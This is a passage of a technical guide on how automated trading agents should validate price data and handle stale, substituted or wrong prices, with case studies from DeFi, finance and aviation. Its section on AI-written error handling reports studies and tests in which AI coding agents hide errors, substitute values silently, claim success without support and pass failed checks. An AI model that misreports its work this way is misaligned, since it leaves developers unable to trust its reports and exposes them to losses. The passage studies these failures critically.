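With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, k = 3 and a volatility of 70 percent, the fraction is 0.005 / (3 × 0.70), or 0.00238. Its square is 0.00000567 years, or 179 seconds. If price changes followed a bell-shaped distribution, a price of that age would be off by more than 0.5 percent about 3 times in 1,000, but this happens more often in practice because real prices jump.

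The table gives the maximum age for other cases, always with k = 3.

| Tolerated error | 20% volatility | 70% volatility | 200% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 0.5% | 37 minutes | 3 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 2% | 9.7 hours | 48 minutes | 6 minutes |

The right age limit for a price depends as much on volatility as on how much error the program can tolerate. A three-minute limit that suits an average day is far too long in a crash, when volatility may be several times higher. A well-designed program therefore recalculates the limit from recent price movements or uses one short enough for a crash from the start.

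Pyth recommends a maximum price age of 60 seconds for lending, 10 to 30 seconds for derivatives, and 300 seconds or more for prices that a program only displays. At 70 percent volatility and k = 3, a 60-second limit corresponds to a tolerance of 0.29 percent, so these recommendations are consistent with the formula for an ordinary cryptocurrency.

A maximum age also lets an opponent choose among recent prices. In Pyth's system, the person who submits a transaction attaches the signed price, and any price within the age limit is accepted. With a limit of 60 seconds, a trader can pick the best price from the last minute. At 70 percent volatility, that price is on average about 0.08 percent better than the current one, which is enough to make a profit if trading costs are lower than that. Pyth suggests delayed settlement, in which the trader commits to an order first and the program uses the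 first price published afterwards.

### A quiet feed and a dead one

Writing a price to a blockchain costs money, so many feeds publish only under certain conditions. Chainlink updates a feed when the price has moved by more than a set percentage (the deviation threshold) or when a set time has passed since the last update (the heartbeat). Some heartbeats last several hours. *Deviation thresholds*, from the oracle provider API3, describes the same arrangement with a one-day heartbeat.

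Suppose a feed has a 0.5 percent threshold and a 24-hour heartbeat. While the feed works, its price is never much more than 0.5 percent wrong, even 20 hours after the last update, because a larger move would have triggered a new one. If the feed has stopped working, the last price could be wrong by any amount. Anyone reading the blockchain gets the same price and timestamp in both cases.

A maximum age is a poor check for a feed that updates when the price moves by a set threshold. If the price follows a random walk, it takes (threshold / volatility)² years on average to move that far, or 27 minutes for a 0.5 percent threshold and 70 percent annual volatility. A three-minute limit would therefore reject most reads from a healthy feed. A limit of just over 24 hours would reject almost none, but a dead feed could go unnoticed for a day, and the price can easily move several percent in that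 time.

Silence becomes more suspicious the longer it lasts. Under the same model, a healthy feed at 70 percent volatility stays silent for two hours or more after only about 1 update in 200. But if the market has calmed to 35 percent, it stays silent that long after about 1 update in 3. To interpret the silence, the program would need to know the current volatility, which is hard to estimate from a silent feed.

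A better check uses evidence from elsewhere. The program can compare the last price with a second source, or use a service like Pyth's, where the caller supplies a freshly signed price and a fixed one-minute limit makes sense. If neither is possible, the program can follow Chainlink's advice to pause or switch to another mode of operation when the heartbeat passes without an update, or sooner if the developer's own limit is shorter. The limit should allow some slack, because a congested network can delay the update that the heartbeat triggers.

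Using one limit for all feeds is usually a mistake. Chainlink notes that the heartbeat and threshold can differ for the same asset on two blockchains, and that a token that represents another asset may have different settings from that asset. If a program multiplies two feeds, the result includes the errors of both.

### Maker's deliberate delay

MakerDAO delays its prices on purpose. Its Oracle Security Module reads a new price about once an hour, stores it as the next price, and starts using it at the following update. A price read at 10:00 takes effect at 11:00 and stays in use until 12:00, so the price in use is between one and two hours old. At 70 percent annual volatility, its typical error is between 0.75 and 1.1 percent.

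In return, people get time to react to a false price before it does damage. If an attacker makes the source report that some collateral is worth nothing, Maker's token holders can see the false price while it is still queued. Authorized addresses can then call `stop()`, which freezes updates and keeps the current price, or `void()`, which freezes updates and erases both the current and queued prices so that later reads fail. As a last resort, Maker can shut the whole system down.

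The module's one-hour delay can be much shorter in practice, because anyone may trigger the update once a new clock hour begins, however late the previous one came. If network congestion delays the 10:00 update until 10:55, a false price that the module picks up then can take effect at 11:00, five minutes later. MakerDAO deliberately accepted this because, with updates on the hour, people know when to look and one transaction can update every price. The project is now called Sky, and its current documentation, *OSM (Oracle Security Module)*, describes the same design.

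The delay would be ruinous for an agent that makes standing offers. A lender can tolerate the delay better because the extra collateral behind each loan can absorb a 1 percent error. But in a real crash, the delay postpones liquidations by at least an hour, which could have been very costly with an asset like LUNA.

### Moonwell's wrong unit

A maximum age for prices, however strict, would not have protected Moonwell, a lending protocol that lost money in February 2026 on a fresh price. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the incident began at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, when a routine change to the price feeds that had gone through a governance vote took effect with one wrong setting.

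The setting determined the dollar price of cbETH, a token that represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on deposit with the network. It should have multiplied the amount of ether per cbETH, about 1.12, by the dollar price of ether. The new setting used only the first number, so Moonwell valued cbETH at about $1.12 when the market price was around $2,200. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that bots and people rushed to take advantage, and that the protocol ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt.

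Suppose a borrower had 10 cbETH as collateral, worth $22,000, and owed $10,000. Moonwell valued the collateral at $11.20, so a liquidator could repay about $10 of the debt and take all ten tokens. The borrower lost the $22,000 of collateral but kept the $10,000 loan, for a net loss of about $12,000. Moonwell was left with $9,990 of unsecured debt. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers had net losses of roughly $2.68 million, in addition to the bad debt.

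The figure of 1.12 came from the expected feed, was current, and was correct as a ratio, but the program treated it as a dollar amount. If each feed had carried a unit that the program could compare with the one it needed, the program could have detected the mismatch between "ether per cbETH" and "dollars per cbETH" before the first liquidation. OPC UA has a status-code flag for a related problem. The server should set the flag when someone changes the unit of a measurement, and the receiving program should not use the value until it has looked up the new unit.

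Rekt reports that Moonwell cut its limits on cbETH within four minutes, but that correcting the feed took five days of voting and waiting.

Commentators have argued over whether an AI system caused the mistake. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the model Claude Opus 4.6 co-authored the faulty code, but the summary is machine-written and labelled as such. Web3 Is Going Just Great reports only that an AI tool at least partly developed the proposed changes. That doesn't establish who or what wrote the wrong setting, or explain why nobody caught the error before the change took effect.

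### Range and rate of change

A range check rejects any price outside limits set in advance. A $500 minimum for cbETH would have stopped the February losses. Three months earlier, in November 2025, Moonwell had needed a maximum. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how a feed valued a single token of another asset, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker borrowed against the false price within 30 seconds, too soon for a person to step in.

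Some protocols build such limits in. The lending protocol Curvance converts any price below a configured minimum to zero, which the rest of the system treats as an oracle error. Chainlink's feeds used to have their own minimum and maximum prices, and the LUNA feed stopped at its minimum in 2022. Chainlink no longer uses these limits on most feeds and tells developers to set their own.

A range check needs wide limits because an asset's price can move a long way in a year, so it catches only prices that are wildly wrong. It can also reject a true price. Even a rule that prices must be positive would have done so in 2020, when the price of American oil for the next delivery fell below zero because traders had nowhere to store it.

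A rate-of-change check compares each price with the previous one and can be much tighter. Under the random walk model, the limit is k × volatility × √(time since the last price). For prices one minute apart at 70 percent annual volatility, k = 3 gives a limit of 0.29 percent. That would block about four good prices on an ordinary day and many more on a busy one, so a practical limit is several times larger. A 10 percent limit would almost never block a good price and would still have caught both of Moonwell's errors.

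This check depends on the previous price being right. If a false price gets through once, the next true one looks like a jump, and the program rejects it. After a real fall of 30 percent, every new price is also too far from the last accepted one, so the program stays stopped until someone confirms the new level. A patient attacker can also move the price in steps that each stay under the limit.

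Reflexer, a lending project with a delay like Maker's, limits how far the price can move in each update. Reflexer's *Dampened Security Module* says this gives people more time to react to an attack or extreme volatility. In a real crash, though, the limited price lags further behind the market with each update.

### When two sources disagree

A second source can catch errors that look normal in every other way. In the price source that OpenZeppelin audited for Compound, a single reporter supplied prices, but the contract accepted a price only if it was close enough to the average on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the blockchain. The average was taken over time because pushing a price up for half an hour costs an attacker much more than pushing it up for a moment. A longer period makes manipulation harder but also makes the average less current.

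The comparison helps only if the sources are independent. Two feeds that take their prices from the same exchange will both repeat its errors, and two feeds that use the same faulty conversion will both report the wrong price of $1.12.

The program also needs a rule for what happens when one source is missing. Zellic's *getUnderlyingPrice*, part of a security assessment of the lending protocol Benqi, lists the cases in which a two-source read should fail, including when both sources are stale or their prices are too far apart. A single stale source is not on the list. If the read then continues with the other source alone, the program still gets a price but can't cross-check it, even though one source has already failed.

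The redesign of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what to do when two sources disagree and there is no way to tell which is right. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

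In the new design, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, the flight computers compare both sensors. If the readings differ by more than a threshold, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. It does not determine which sensor is wrong or average the readings, since the average would also be wrong. Disabling MCAS is safe because the pilots can fly without it, even though the aircraft as a whole has no safe state in the air.

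Two sensors can still fail the same way, for example by freezing at the same angle. Boeing therefore also limited what MCAS can do when the sensors agree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling on the control column. A cap on order size similarly limits what a trading program can do when a wrong price passes its checks.

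With three sources, a program can often continue despite a disagreement by taking the middle value. A single wrong source, however extreme, can't push that value outside the range of the other two. If one source drops out, the program should stop when the remaining two disagree.

### Stated uncertainty

Pyth's prices come from more than 120 firms, and each price includes a confidence interval that shows how closely its sources agree. In Pyth's example, Apple shares are priced at $122.76, plus or minus 1.5 cents. The interval widens when prices differ between exchanges, which can happen when one exchange blocks withdrawals and traders can no longer even out the difference. Pyth suggests pausing when the interval exceeds a set share of the price, such as 2 percent. The sample program in *Integrating Pyth Network Price Feeds* (rya-sge, 2026) uses the same 2 percent limit and also requires the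 price to be positive and no more than 60 seconds old.

A lender can also value collateral at the bottom of the interval and debt at the top, as Pyth recommends, so that uncertainty reduces how much a borrower can take out. This is sensible for new loans, but if the lender also applied it to liquidations, a borrower could lose collateral merely because prices briefly differed between exchanges.

A narrow interval shows that the contributors agree, but they may all be wrong. The interval also covers only the price it arrived with. Moonwell's ratio of 1.12 would have passed an interval check if it had come with a very narrow interval.

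### Checking again just before the action

A price that passed every test can go stale before the agent acts on it. An agent might read a price, spend a minute planning and then wait an hour for its owner's approval. At 70 percent volatility, a price that could be trusted to within 0.3 percent at the first check is typically off by 0.75 percent when the order goes out. The agent should therefore check the price's age immediately before acting and read a new price if the old one has expired. If the new price differs too much from the one the owner saw, the agent should ask for approval again.

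On a blockchain, the check and the action can be part of the same transaction, so nothing comes between them. Elsewhere there is always a gap between the two, but the program can send a condition along with the action. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and the exchange applies that limit at the moment of the trade. An expiry time cancels the order if it gets stuck on the way.

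A limit order protects the morning buying program well even when the program's price is wrong. If the program uses a leftover default of $1, it orders 1,000 units but offers no more than about $1 for each, so nobody sells when the market price is $50. If its price is four times too high, it buys a quarter of the intended amount at the market price. A limit order protects a program that sells to raise a fixed sum less, because a price that is too low makes the program sell too many units, and a minimum price based on the same number doesn't prevent that.

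### A checked read

The pseudocode below shows the buying program's checks in order. The function returns either a `Price` or a `NoPrice`, which contains a reason but no number. A missing timestamp, unit or source counts as a failed check. The program stores `last_good` only after a read has passed every check. On the first run, or after a real price crash, a person has to set `last_good`.

```
function checked_read(asset, limits, last_good):
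    a = fetch(first_source[asset],  timeout = 2 s)
    b = fetch(second_source[asset], timeout = 2 s)

    for reply in (a, b):
        if reply is missing or reply.status != GOOD:
            return NoPrice("source failed")
        if reply.origin != the expected source and route:
            return NoPrice("substituted value")
        if reply.source_time is missing:
            return NoPrice("age unknown")
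        age = now() - reply.source_time          # both in seconds
        if age > limits.max_age or age < -5:
            return NoPrice("stale, or from the future")
        if reply.unit != limits.unit:            # "USD per cbETH"
            return NoPrice("wrong unit")
        if reply.value < limits.low or reply.value > limits.high:
            return NoPrice("out of range")

    change = abs(a.value / last_good.value - 1)
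    if change > limits.max_change(a.source_time - last_good.source_time):
        return NoPrice("moved too fast")
    if abs(a.value / b.value - 1) > limits.max_gap:
        return NoPrice("sources disagree")
    if a.confidence is missing or
       a.confidence / a.value > limits.max_uncertainty:
        return NoPrice("too uncertain")

    return Price(a.value, a.unit, a.source_time, a.origin)

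# immediately before the order, after any planning or approval
p = checked_read("cbETH", limits, last_good)
if p is NoPrice:
    record(p.reason)
    place no order
else:
    last_good = p
    quantity = min(budget / p.value, limits.max_quantity)
    place limit order: buy quantity, pay at most p.value * 1.005,
                       expire after 30 s
```

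## How substitute values slip in unmarked

The checked read refuses a substituted value only if the reply's origin reveals the substitution. Often nothing does, because the programmer who wrote an earlier stage wanted it to return a number whatever happened. In Python, such a stage might look like this:

```python
def get_price(asset):
    try:
        reply = requests.get(PRICE_SERVER + asset, timeout=2)
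        price = float(reply.json()["price"])
        last_price[asset] = price
        return price
    except Exception:
        return last_price.get(asset, 1.0)
```

The function requests a price, stores it and returns it. If anything goes wrong, the last two lines return the stored price, or 1.0 if there is none, so the caller always receives an ordinary number.

The stored price is a reasonable guess during a network fault that lasts a few seconds. But `except Exception` catches almost every kind of error, including many that last until someone fixes them, such as the server's owner renaming the `price` field or a colleague misspelling a variable nearby. When Pyth's price server began to require an access key, a program with this handler and no key would have kept trading at its last stored price, then switched to a price of 1 when restarted.

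Some substitutes take only a few characters of code. In Python, `reply.get("price", 1.0)` returns 1.0 if the reply has no price. In JavaScript, `price || lastPrice` returns the last price if the new one is missing, but also if it really is zero. Programmers often write such code for an understandable reason, such as an overnight crash, and it stays in the program because nothing draws attention to it.

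### A default price: Goldman Sachs in 2013

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to American exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a contract giving its owner the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100, at a price fixed in advance.

The orders began as internal offers to trade, which Goldman called axes. An axe was supposed to wait inside Goldman's system until a suitable customer order arrived. Its price and size depended on conditions, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case. A configuration error in new software converted axes into live orders and priced them all at $1, according to the regulator's announcement (SEC, 2015).

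The announcement gives no reason for the $1 price, but it had the same effect as a leftover default because every order carried it, whatever the option was worth. An order to sell at $1 loses money if the option is worth $5, and so does an order to buy at $1 if the option is worth 10 cents. Other traders could pick whichever orders favoured them. A limit price normally protects against a bad trade, but it couldn't here because the limit itself was wrong.

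About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market's opening. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that Goldman could have lost $500 million. It lost $38 million instead, because exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors. Traders on a blockchain usually don't have this protection, because nobody can cancel a completed transaction.

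Goldman had two protections that could have stopped the orders. Its price checks allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during normal hours, and the SEC found that the normal limits would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Its circuit breakers blocked outgoing orders when there were too many, but staff repeatedly lifted these blocks before the opening and for two minutes after it. The SEC found that the employees responsible didn't fully understand the firm's rules for lifting them. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

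### A remembered value: Qantas flight 72

A remembered value is usually much closer to the truth than a default, and for a second or two it may be the best estimate available. Flight computers on the Airbus A330 used remembered values this way for years, until a rare fault exposed a mistake in what the computers did when they stopped using one.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units on the aircraft supplied its flight computers with air data, including the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One unit began sending intermittent false values, called spikes. Two minutes later, the computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the nose down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

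The faulty unit did not mark its data as invalid, so the computers had to find the errors by comparing the three units. FlightGlobal describes the rule they followed. If the values differed too much, the computers used the most recent valid one for 1.2 seconds. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the faulty unit sends spikes of 50:

1. The first spike arrives. It disagrees with the other units, so the computers ignore it and use the remembered value of 2 degrees.
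2. The faulty unit briefly sends correct values again.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers stop using the remembered value. If a second spike arrives just then, they accept it as valid.
4. The computers average the first two units. One of these is the faulty unit, so the result is (50 + 2) / 2, or 26 degrees. An angle that high normally means that the wing is about to lose its lift, so they push the nose down.

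The computers' error was to treat the fault as over once the 1.2 seconds had passed, without evidence that the unit had recovered. The remembered value itself did no harm.

Airbus's redesigned software has no 1.2-second memory, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. It still averages the values from the first two units, but also monitors each unit for inconsistent or oscillating values and rejects a faulty one for the rest of the flight. Taking the middle of the three values would also have ignored a single faulty unit.

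The old rule had worked well against isolated spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known dive resulting from the flaw in over 28 million flight hours. The investigators never established what caused the spikes. *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*, a summary of their findings, notes that the designers in the early 1990s did not fully consider the effects of frequent spikes.

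A trading program can make the same mistake more slowly. The rate-of-change check described earlier allows a larger change as more time passes since the last good price. With k = 3 and 70 percent volatility, a feed stuck 10 percent too high fails the check at first but passes after about 20 hours, though it is still wrong. A second source would still expose the error. If there is none, a person should confirm the new price before the program uses it.

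### A fixed price: xUSD and USR

Some lending markets use no price feed for certain stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Instead, the people who set up the market write the price into its configuration. The lending program cannot distinguish this constant from any other oracle price. It is always available, never moves too fast and is always within range.

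In March 2026, an attacker obtained a key that authorized the creation of USR, a stablecoin issued by the project Resolv. According to BingX's *DeFi's hardcoded-oracle failure strikes again*, the attacker deposited between $100,000 and $200,000 and used the key to create 80 million USR. Resolv's program enforced a minimum on the number of new tokens but no maximum, a gap identified in one of its 18 audits. The attacker sold the tokens for ether worth about $24 million, and the price of USR fell to a few cents.

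Lenders that accepted wstUSR, a token that represents USR on deposit, kept valuing it at $1.13, although Omer Goldberg, founder of the risk-management firm Chaos Labs, saw it trading at about 63 cents. With a lending cap of 80 percent, a borrower could buy a token for 63 cents, borrow 90 cents against it, and profit by never repaying, as with LUNA at Venus.

Fluid, one of the lenders, took on more than $10 million of bad debt in a day and covered it with a short-term loan. The collapse also affected 15 vaults on Morpho, a lending platform where outside managers called curators choose the collateral and its price source. Some curators' bots reportedly kept moving deposits into the affected vaults for hours.

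An earlier, larger case occurred in November 2025, when xUSD, a stablecoin issued by Stream Finance, collapsed while lenders' oracles failed to update its price. Estimates of the money at risk, which is not the same as the money lost, range from $285 million to $700 million.

Morpho's co-founder Paul Frambot argues that a platform can't enforce the right safeguards for every situation, and that strict rules could block legitimate strategies. Critics reply that curators earn fees from risky collateral while depositors bear the losses. Both points seem right, which is a reason to let curators choose the oracle but make them bear part of any loss.

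### When a fixed price protected borrowers

Protocols that fix a stablecoin's price usually do so to keep brief market swings from triggering liquidations. This worked in October 2025, when the stablecoin USDe fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance during a market crash but stayed close to a dollar on other large markets. The lending protocol Aave valued USDe at the price of USDT, a larger stablecoin, so its borrowers avoided liquidation.

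Suppose a borrower had 100,000 USDe as collateral and owed 80,000 USDT. At Binance's price, the collateral was worth $65,000, less than the debt, so a lender using that price would have sold it. At Aave's price, it was worth $100,000, so the collateral would not have been sold. If USDT had fallen, the collateral and the debt would have lost value together, so a loan in USDT would have been just as safe.

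The fixed price was right for USDe and wrong for USR because USDe still had its backing, while the attacker's 80 million USR had almost none. USDe's low price was mostly a local problem at Binance. A lender can't tell these cases apart by a low market price alone, so one that fixes the price needs other evidence, such as the issuer's reserves or the token supply. USR's supply jumped by 80 million within minutes, and anyone could see this on the blockchain.

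A lender can also use the two prices for different decisions. If the market price falls several percent below the fixed one, the lender can refuse new loans against the token but leave existing loans alone. This would have blocked the profitable borrowing against wstUSR, and with USDe a lender would have lost only some new business. But if the token never recovers, the collateral behind existing loans loses its value while the lender waits, so the lender needs a deadline for someone to decide which price is right.

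### A clamp: Aave's price cap

A clamp replaces any value outside a limit with the limit itself and lets the program continue, whereas a range check would reject the value and stop the action. Aave uses a clamp to protect itself against falsely high prices of tokens such as wstETH.

Like cbETH, wstETH represents ether on deposit with the Ethereum network. Each token is worth slightly more ether every week as interest builds up. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, by the firm that ran the oracle, gives the growth as about 0.06 to 0.08 percent a week. A sudden jump is therefore suspicious, and Aave's program caps the exchange rate between wstETH and ether. In simplified form:

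cap = reference rate × (1 + allowed annual growth × years since the reference date)

The reference rate and its date have to match, because the date determines how much growth the program allows. By March 2026, both were more than a year out of date. This was harmless, since the old rate came with more than a year of allowed growth. The trouble began on 10 March, when an automated agent tried to update them:

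1. The agent chose the exchange rate of seven days earlier, 1.2282, as the new reference rate.
2. This required an increase of 6.1 percent, from about 1.158. Aave's program allows at most 3 percent every three days, so the reference rate rose only to about 1.192.
3. The reference date still moved all the way to seven days earlier.
4. The cap was now 1.192 plus one week of allowed growth, or 1.1939. The true rate was about 1.228, so the program replaced it with the cap.

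The new reference rate of 1.192 and its date were each plausible alone. Judging by wstETH's usual growth, though, the rate was about ten months too old for the date.

The substitution lowered the price of wstETH by about 2.85 percent. Aave lets some users borrow very close to the value of their collateral if the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. Suppose the limit is 95 percent of the collateral's value and a borrower owes 93 ether against wstETH worth 100 ether. After the update, Aave values the collateral at 97.15 ether and the limit drops to 92.3 ether, which is less than the debt, so anyone may liquidate the loan.

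The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. The $26 million in the headline is the value of the liquidated positions, and the borrowers lost much less. Liquidators gained about 499 ether, or roughly $1 million, which is 3.7 percent of the collateral's value. Aave had no bad debt because the false price was too low. It planned to compensate the borrowers with 141.5 ether recovered after the incident and up to 345 ether from its treasury.

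LlamaRisk, another firm that monitors risk for Aave, points out in its *Post-Mortem* that this was the agent's first update. The 3 percent limit was fixed and public, so a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the problem. Even comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate would have been enough. LlamaRisk was asking for the power to co-sign such updates, which gave it an interest in criticizing the existing process. But Chaos Labs accepted responsibility and planned to add that comparison, so the technical point isn't in dispute.

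According to LlamaRisk, a check called `isCapped()` would have shown that Aave's cap was holding the price down, but the liquidations went ahead anyway. Marking a substitute value only helps if the step that decides whether to act reads the mark.

On Aave's forum, someone suggested pausing liquidations when the oracle's price drops abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which must sometimes sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated rate. That is a good reason to keep the cap for new loans, but Aave could still pause liquidations while the cap is active. The pause would have to be short, because otherwise anyone able to push the reported rate above the cap could block liquidations indefinitely.

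### A second source: Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues in *Avoiding Fallback in Distributed Systems* that engineers should almost never build fallbacks. That would include falling back to a value from a second source, which sounds safer than a constant or a clamp because somebody measured it.

His main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon had begun to show current shipping speeds for all the products on its website. The database that held the speeds couldn't keep up with the website's traffic, so each web server cached recent answers. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. The servers were stuck waiting for answers, so no page on the site would load.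 Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped work because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no shipping speeds.

The design was contradictory. Amazon didn't need the caches if the database could handle the traffic, and if it couldn't, the fallback was bound to fail once enough caches failed. Gabrielson argues more generally that a fallback must be worse than the normal method in some way, or engineers would use it all the time, so a system that falls back switches to a worse method when something has already gone wrong.

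Fallbacks are also hard to test. A test that switched off one cache would have passed, because the database could serve one extra server. The problem appeared only when many caches failed together. Since a fallback rarely runs, a bug in it can stay hidden for months or years, by which time the engineers who wrote the fallback may have forgotten how it works.

Amazon's database returned correct shipping speeds, so the extra load caused the damage, not false values. But the argument about testing also applies to prices. Suppose a program reads a price every minute and its main source fails for ten minutes twice a year. A backup source used only during those failures supplies 20 of about 526,000 reads a year. If the backup's owner starts quoting prices in cents, the program's owner won't find out until one of those 20 reads, and those reads are more likely than most to happen when the market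 is turbulent.

Gabrielson recommends several alternatives. The simplest is to put the effort into making the normal method more reliable. Another is to return the error to the caller, which can try again or give up. For an agent that acts on prices, this amounts to failing closed. A third is to send data before anyone needs it. AWS delivers security credentials to its customers' servers in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in delivery does no harm. Sending data early is little help with a price that expires after three minutes.

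For prices, the most useful alternative is failover, or switching to an equivalent source that is already in regular use. Both sources run all the time, and the system treats them as equally valid, for instance by choosing between their answers at random. If one source starts reporting prices in cents, the two disagree on the next read, while the other source still works and there is time to fix the problem.

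Losing one of two sources also removes the comparison between them, so a program that must continue after such a loss needs three.

Gabrielson draws on one company's experience with services whose customers can usually retry. He still accepts that some systems need a fallback, and he advises running it as often as possible.

### When a substitute is sound

A designer should judge a substitute by the action it leads to, because a number that looks plausible can still lead to a harmful one. The same substitute can be safe for one action and ruinous for another:

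| Substitute | Reasonable use | Dangerous use |
|---|---|---|
| Last price, a few minutes old | Showing the owner a balance with the time of the price | Leaving standing offers to trade |
| Zero for a missing collateral price | Refusing new loans against the collateral | Liquidating existing loans |
| One dollar for a stablecoin | Leaving existing loans alone during a brief dip | Granting new loans during the same dip |
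| Zero for an order quantity | Skipping a day's purchase | Cancelling a trade that limits the owner's losses |

Whether a substitute price is safe to use depends on what the caller will do with it, and a function that returns only a price doesn't have that information. The function should therefore mark the price as a substitute and let the code that performs the action determine whether to use it.

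A substitute also needs a time limit, counted from when the source produced the value, not from when the fault began. If the maximum age is three minutes and the last price was two minutes old when the feed failed, the program may use it for one more minute. When the time runs out, the program should halt until the source has passed its checks again. The flight computers on Qantas 72 had a time limit but did not require the source to pass its checks again.

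The function at the start of this section can meet these conditions with a few changes:

```python
def get_price(asset):
    try:
        price = fetch_price(asset)      # value, unit, source_time, origin
        last_price[asset] = price
        return price
    except TimeoutError:
        old = last_price.get(asset)
        if old is None:
            return NoPrice("timeout, nothing stored")
        return replace(old, origin="remembered")
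```

This version substitutes the stored price only after a timeout. Any other error stops the program, so the owner learns of a renamed field or a missing key the same day. The stored price keeps its original timestamp, but its origin is now marked "remembered", so the checked read rejects it. A program that only displays prices can accept the stored price and show its age.

Fair-value pricing in mutual funds also meets these conditions, since the fund replaces its estimate every day.

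### Error handling written by AI

AI coding assistants may be making silent fallbacks more common. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described an informal test in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He gave several OpenAI models a program that crashed because it referred to a column that wasn't in its data. The older models usually helped the programmer find the problem, but GPT-5 substituted each row's number for the missing column, so the program ran without an error and produced meaningless results.

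In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) compared 955 files attributed to AI coding agents with 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. A program scanned the files for signs of hidden failure, such as an error handler that reports success after a failed attempt to save data. It found 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had more in each of the three languages tested.

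The clearest difference was in error handlers that catch too much or hide the error, where the AI files had 263 failures and the human files had 185. A separate check for fallbacks scattered through the code found almost no difference, with 33 failures in the AI files and 35 in the human files. The study is therefore better evidence that AI agents hide errors than that they substitute values. A function that hides an error usually still has to return something, so the two often occur together, but Parris didn't measure how often the returned value was a substitute.

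The scanner is Parris's own, and some of the handlers it flags may be deliberate and harmless. The files were not matched by purpose, and code for a website may handle errors differently from code for a database. But some of the human files may contain undisclosed AI-written code, which would make the true difference larger.

Parris suggests that training is the cause. People who rate a model's code penalize a crash more than a wrong result that looks fine, so the model learns to avoid crashes. This is plausible but untested. Comparing models before and after training on human ratings would test it directly, but Parris leaves that for future work.

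In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 user reports of problems with AI coding tools and rated 326 of them as high or critical. They found that agents unable to complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed success without support instead of stopping. In one case, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent never checked the size of the data and chose a database for large companies at $375 a month. The developer discovered this six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Such reports show that these failures happen, but not how often, because people rarely report a task that went well.

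Models also invent substitutes when no correct answer exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 openly available models on impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54 percent of their answers and refused in 31 percent. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they could refuse far more often before wrong refusals became a nuisance. Close to half of the invented solutions compiled and ran, and were wrong only in their comments or explanations.

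Asking another model to review the code may not help much. Parris gave a language model three files and the same list of checks that the scanner used. The scanner reported 7 failed checks in one file and 8 in another, and the model marked all of them as passed. In the third file, the model missed 2 of the 7 failures that the scanner reported. Some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, but probably not all.

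A more reliable test is to run the program with a broken price source. In separate runs, the programmer can disconnect the server, rename the price field in its reply, remove the access key, or restart the program with no stored price. If the program still places an order in any of these runs, the code contains a silent fallback.

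## What the agent does when it halts, and how it resumes

If the checked read returns no price, the morning buying program places no order. This halts the program completely, because all it does is buy. Other agents have several things under way when a read fails. A trading agent may have offers waiting at an exchange, a position that is losing money, and a broker asking for cash, and an instruction to "halt" doesn't specify what to do about any of them. The designer has to decide how the agent handles each action, starting with whether the action needs a price.

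### A trading agent's actions

Suppose an agent trades shares with partly borrowed money and its price feed stops updating. It may have resting orders, which are offers waiting at the exchange until someone accepts them. It may also have a stop-loss, an order to sell once the price falls to a set level. It may face a margin call, a broker's demand for more cash when losses have reduced the collateral for its loan.

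| Action | Does it need a price? | During a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open a position | Yes, to decide whether to buy and how much | Refuse |
| Add to a position | Yes, for the same reasons | Refuse |
| Reduce a position | Usually to decide on the sale, but not to carry it out | Only if a person asks for it |
| Cancel resting orders | No | Do it at once |
| Leave a stop-loss in place | No, if the exchange holds the order | Leave it alone |
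| Pay a margin call | No, because the broker names the amount | Pay up to a fixed limit and alert the owner |

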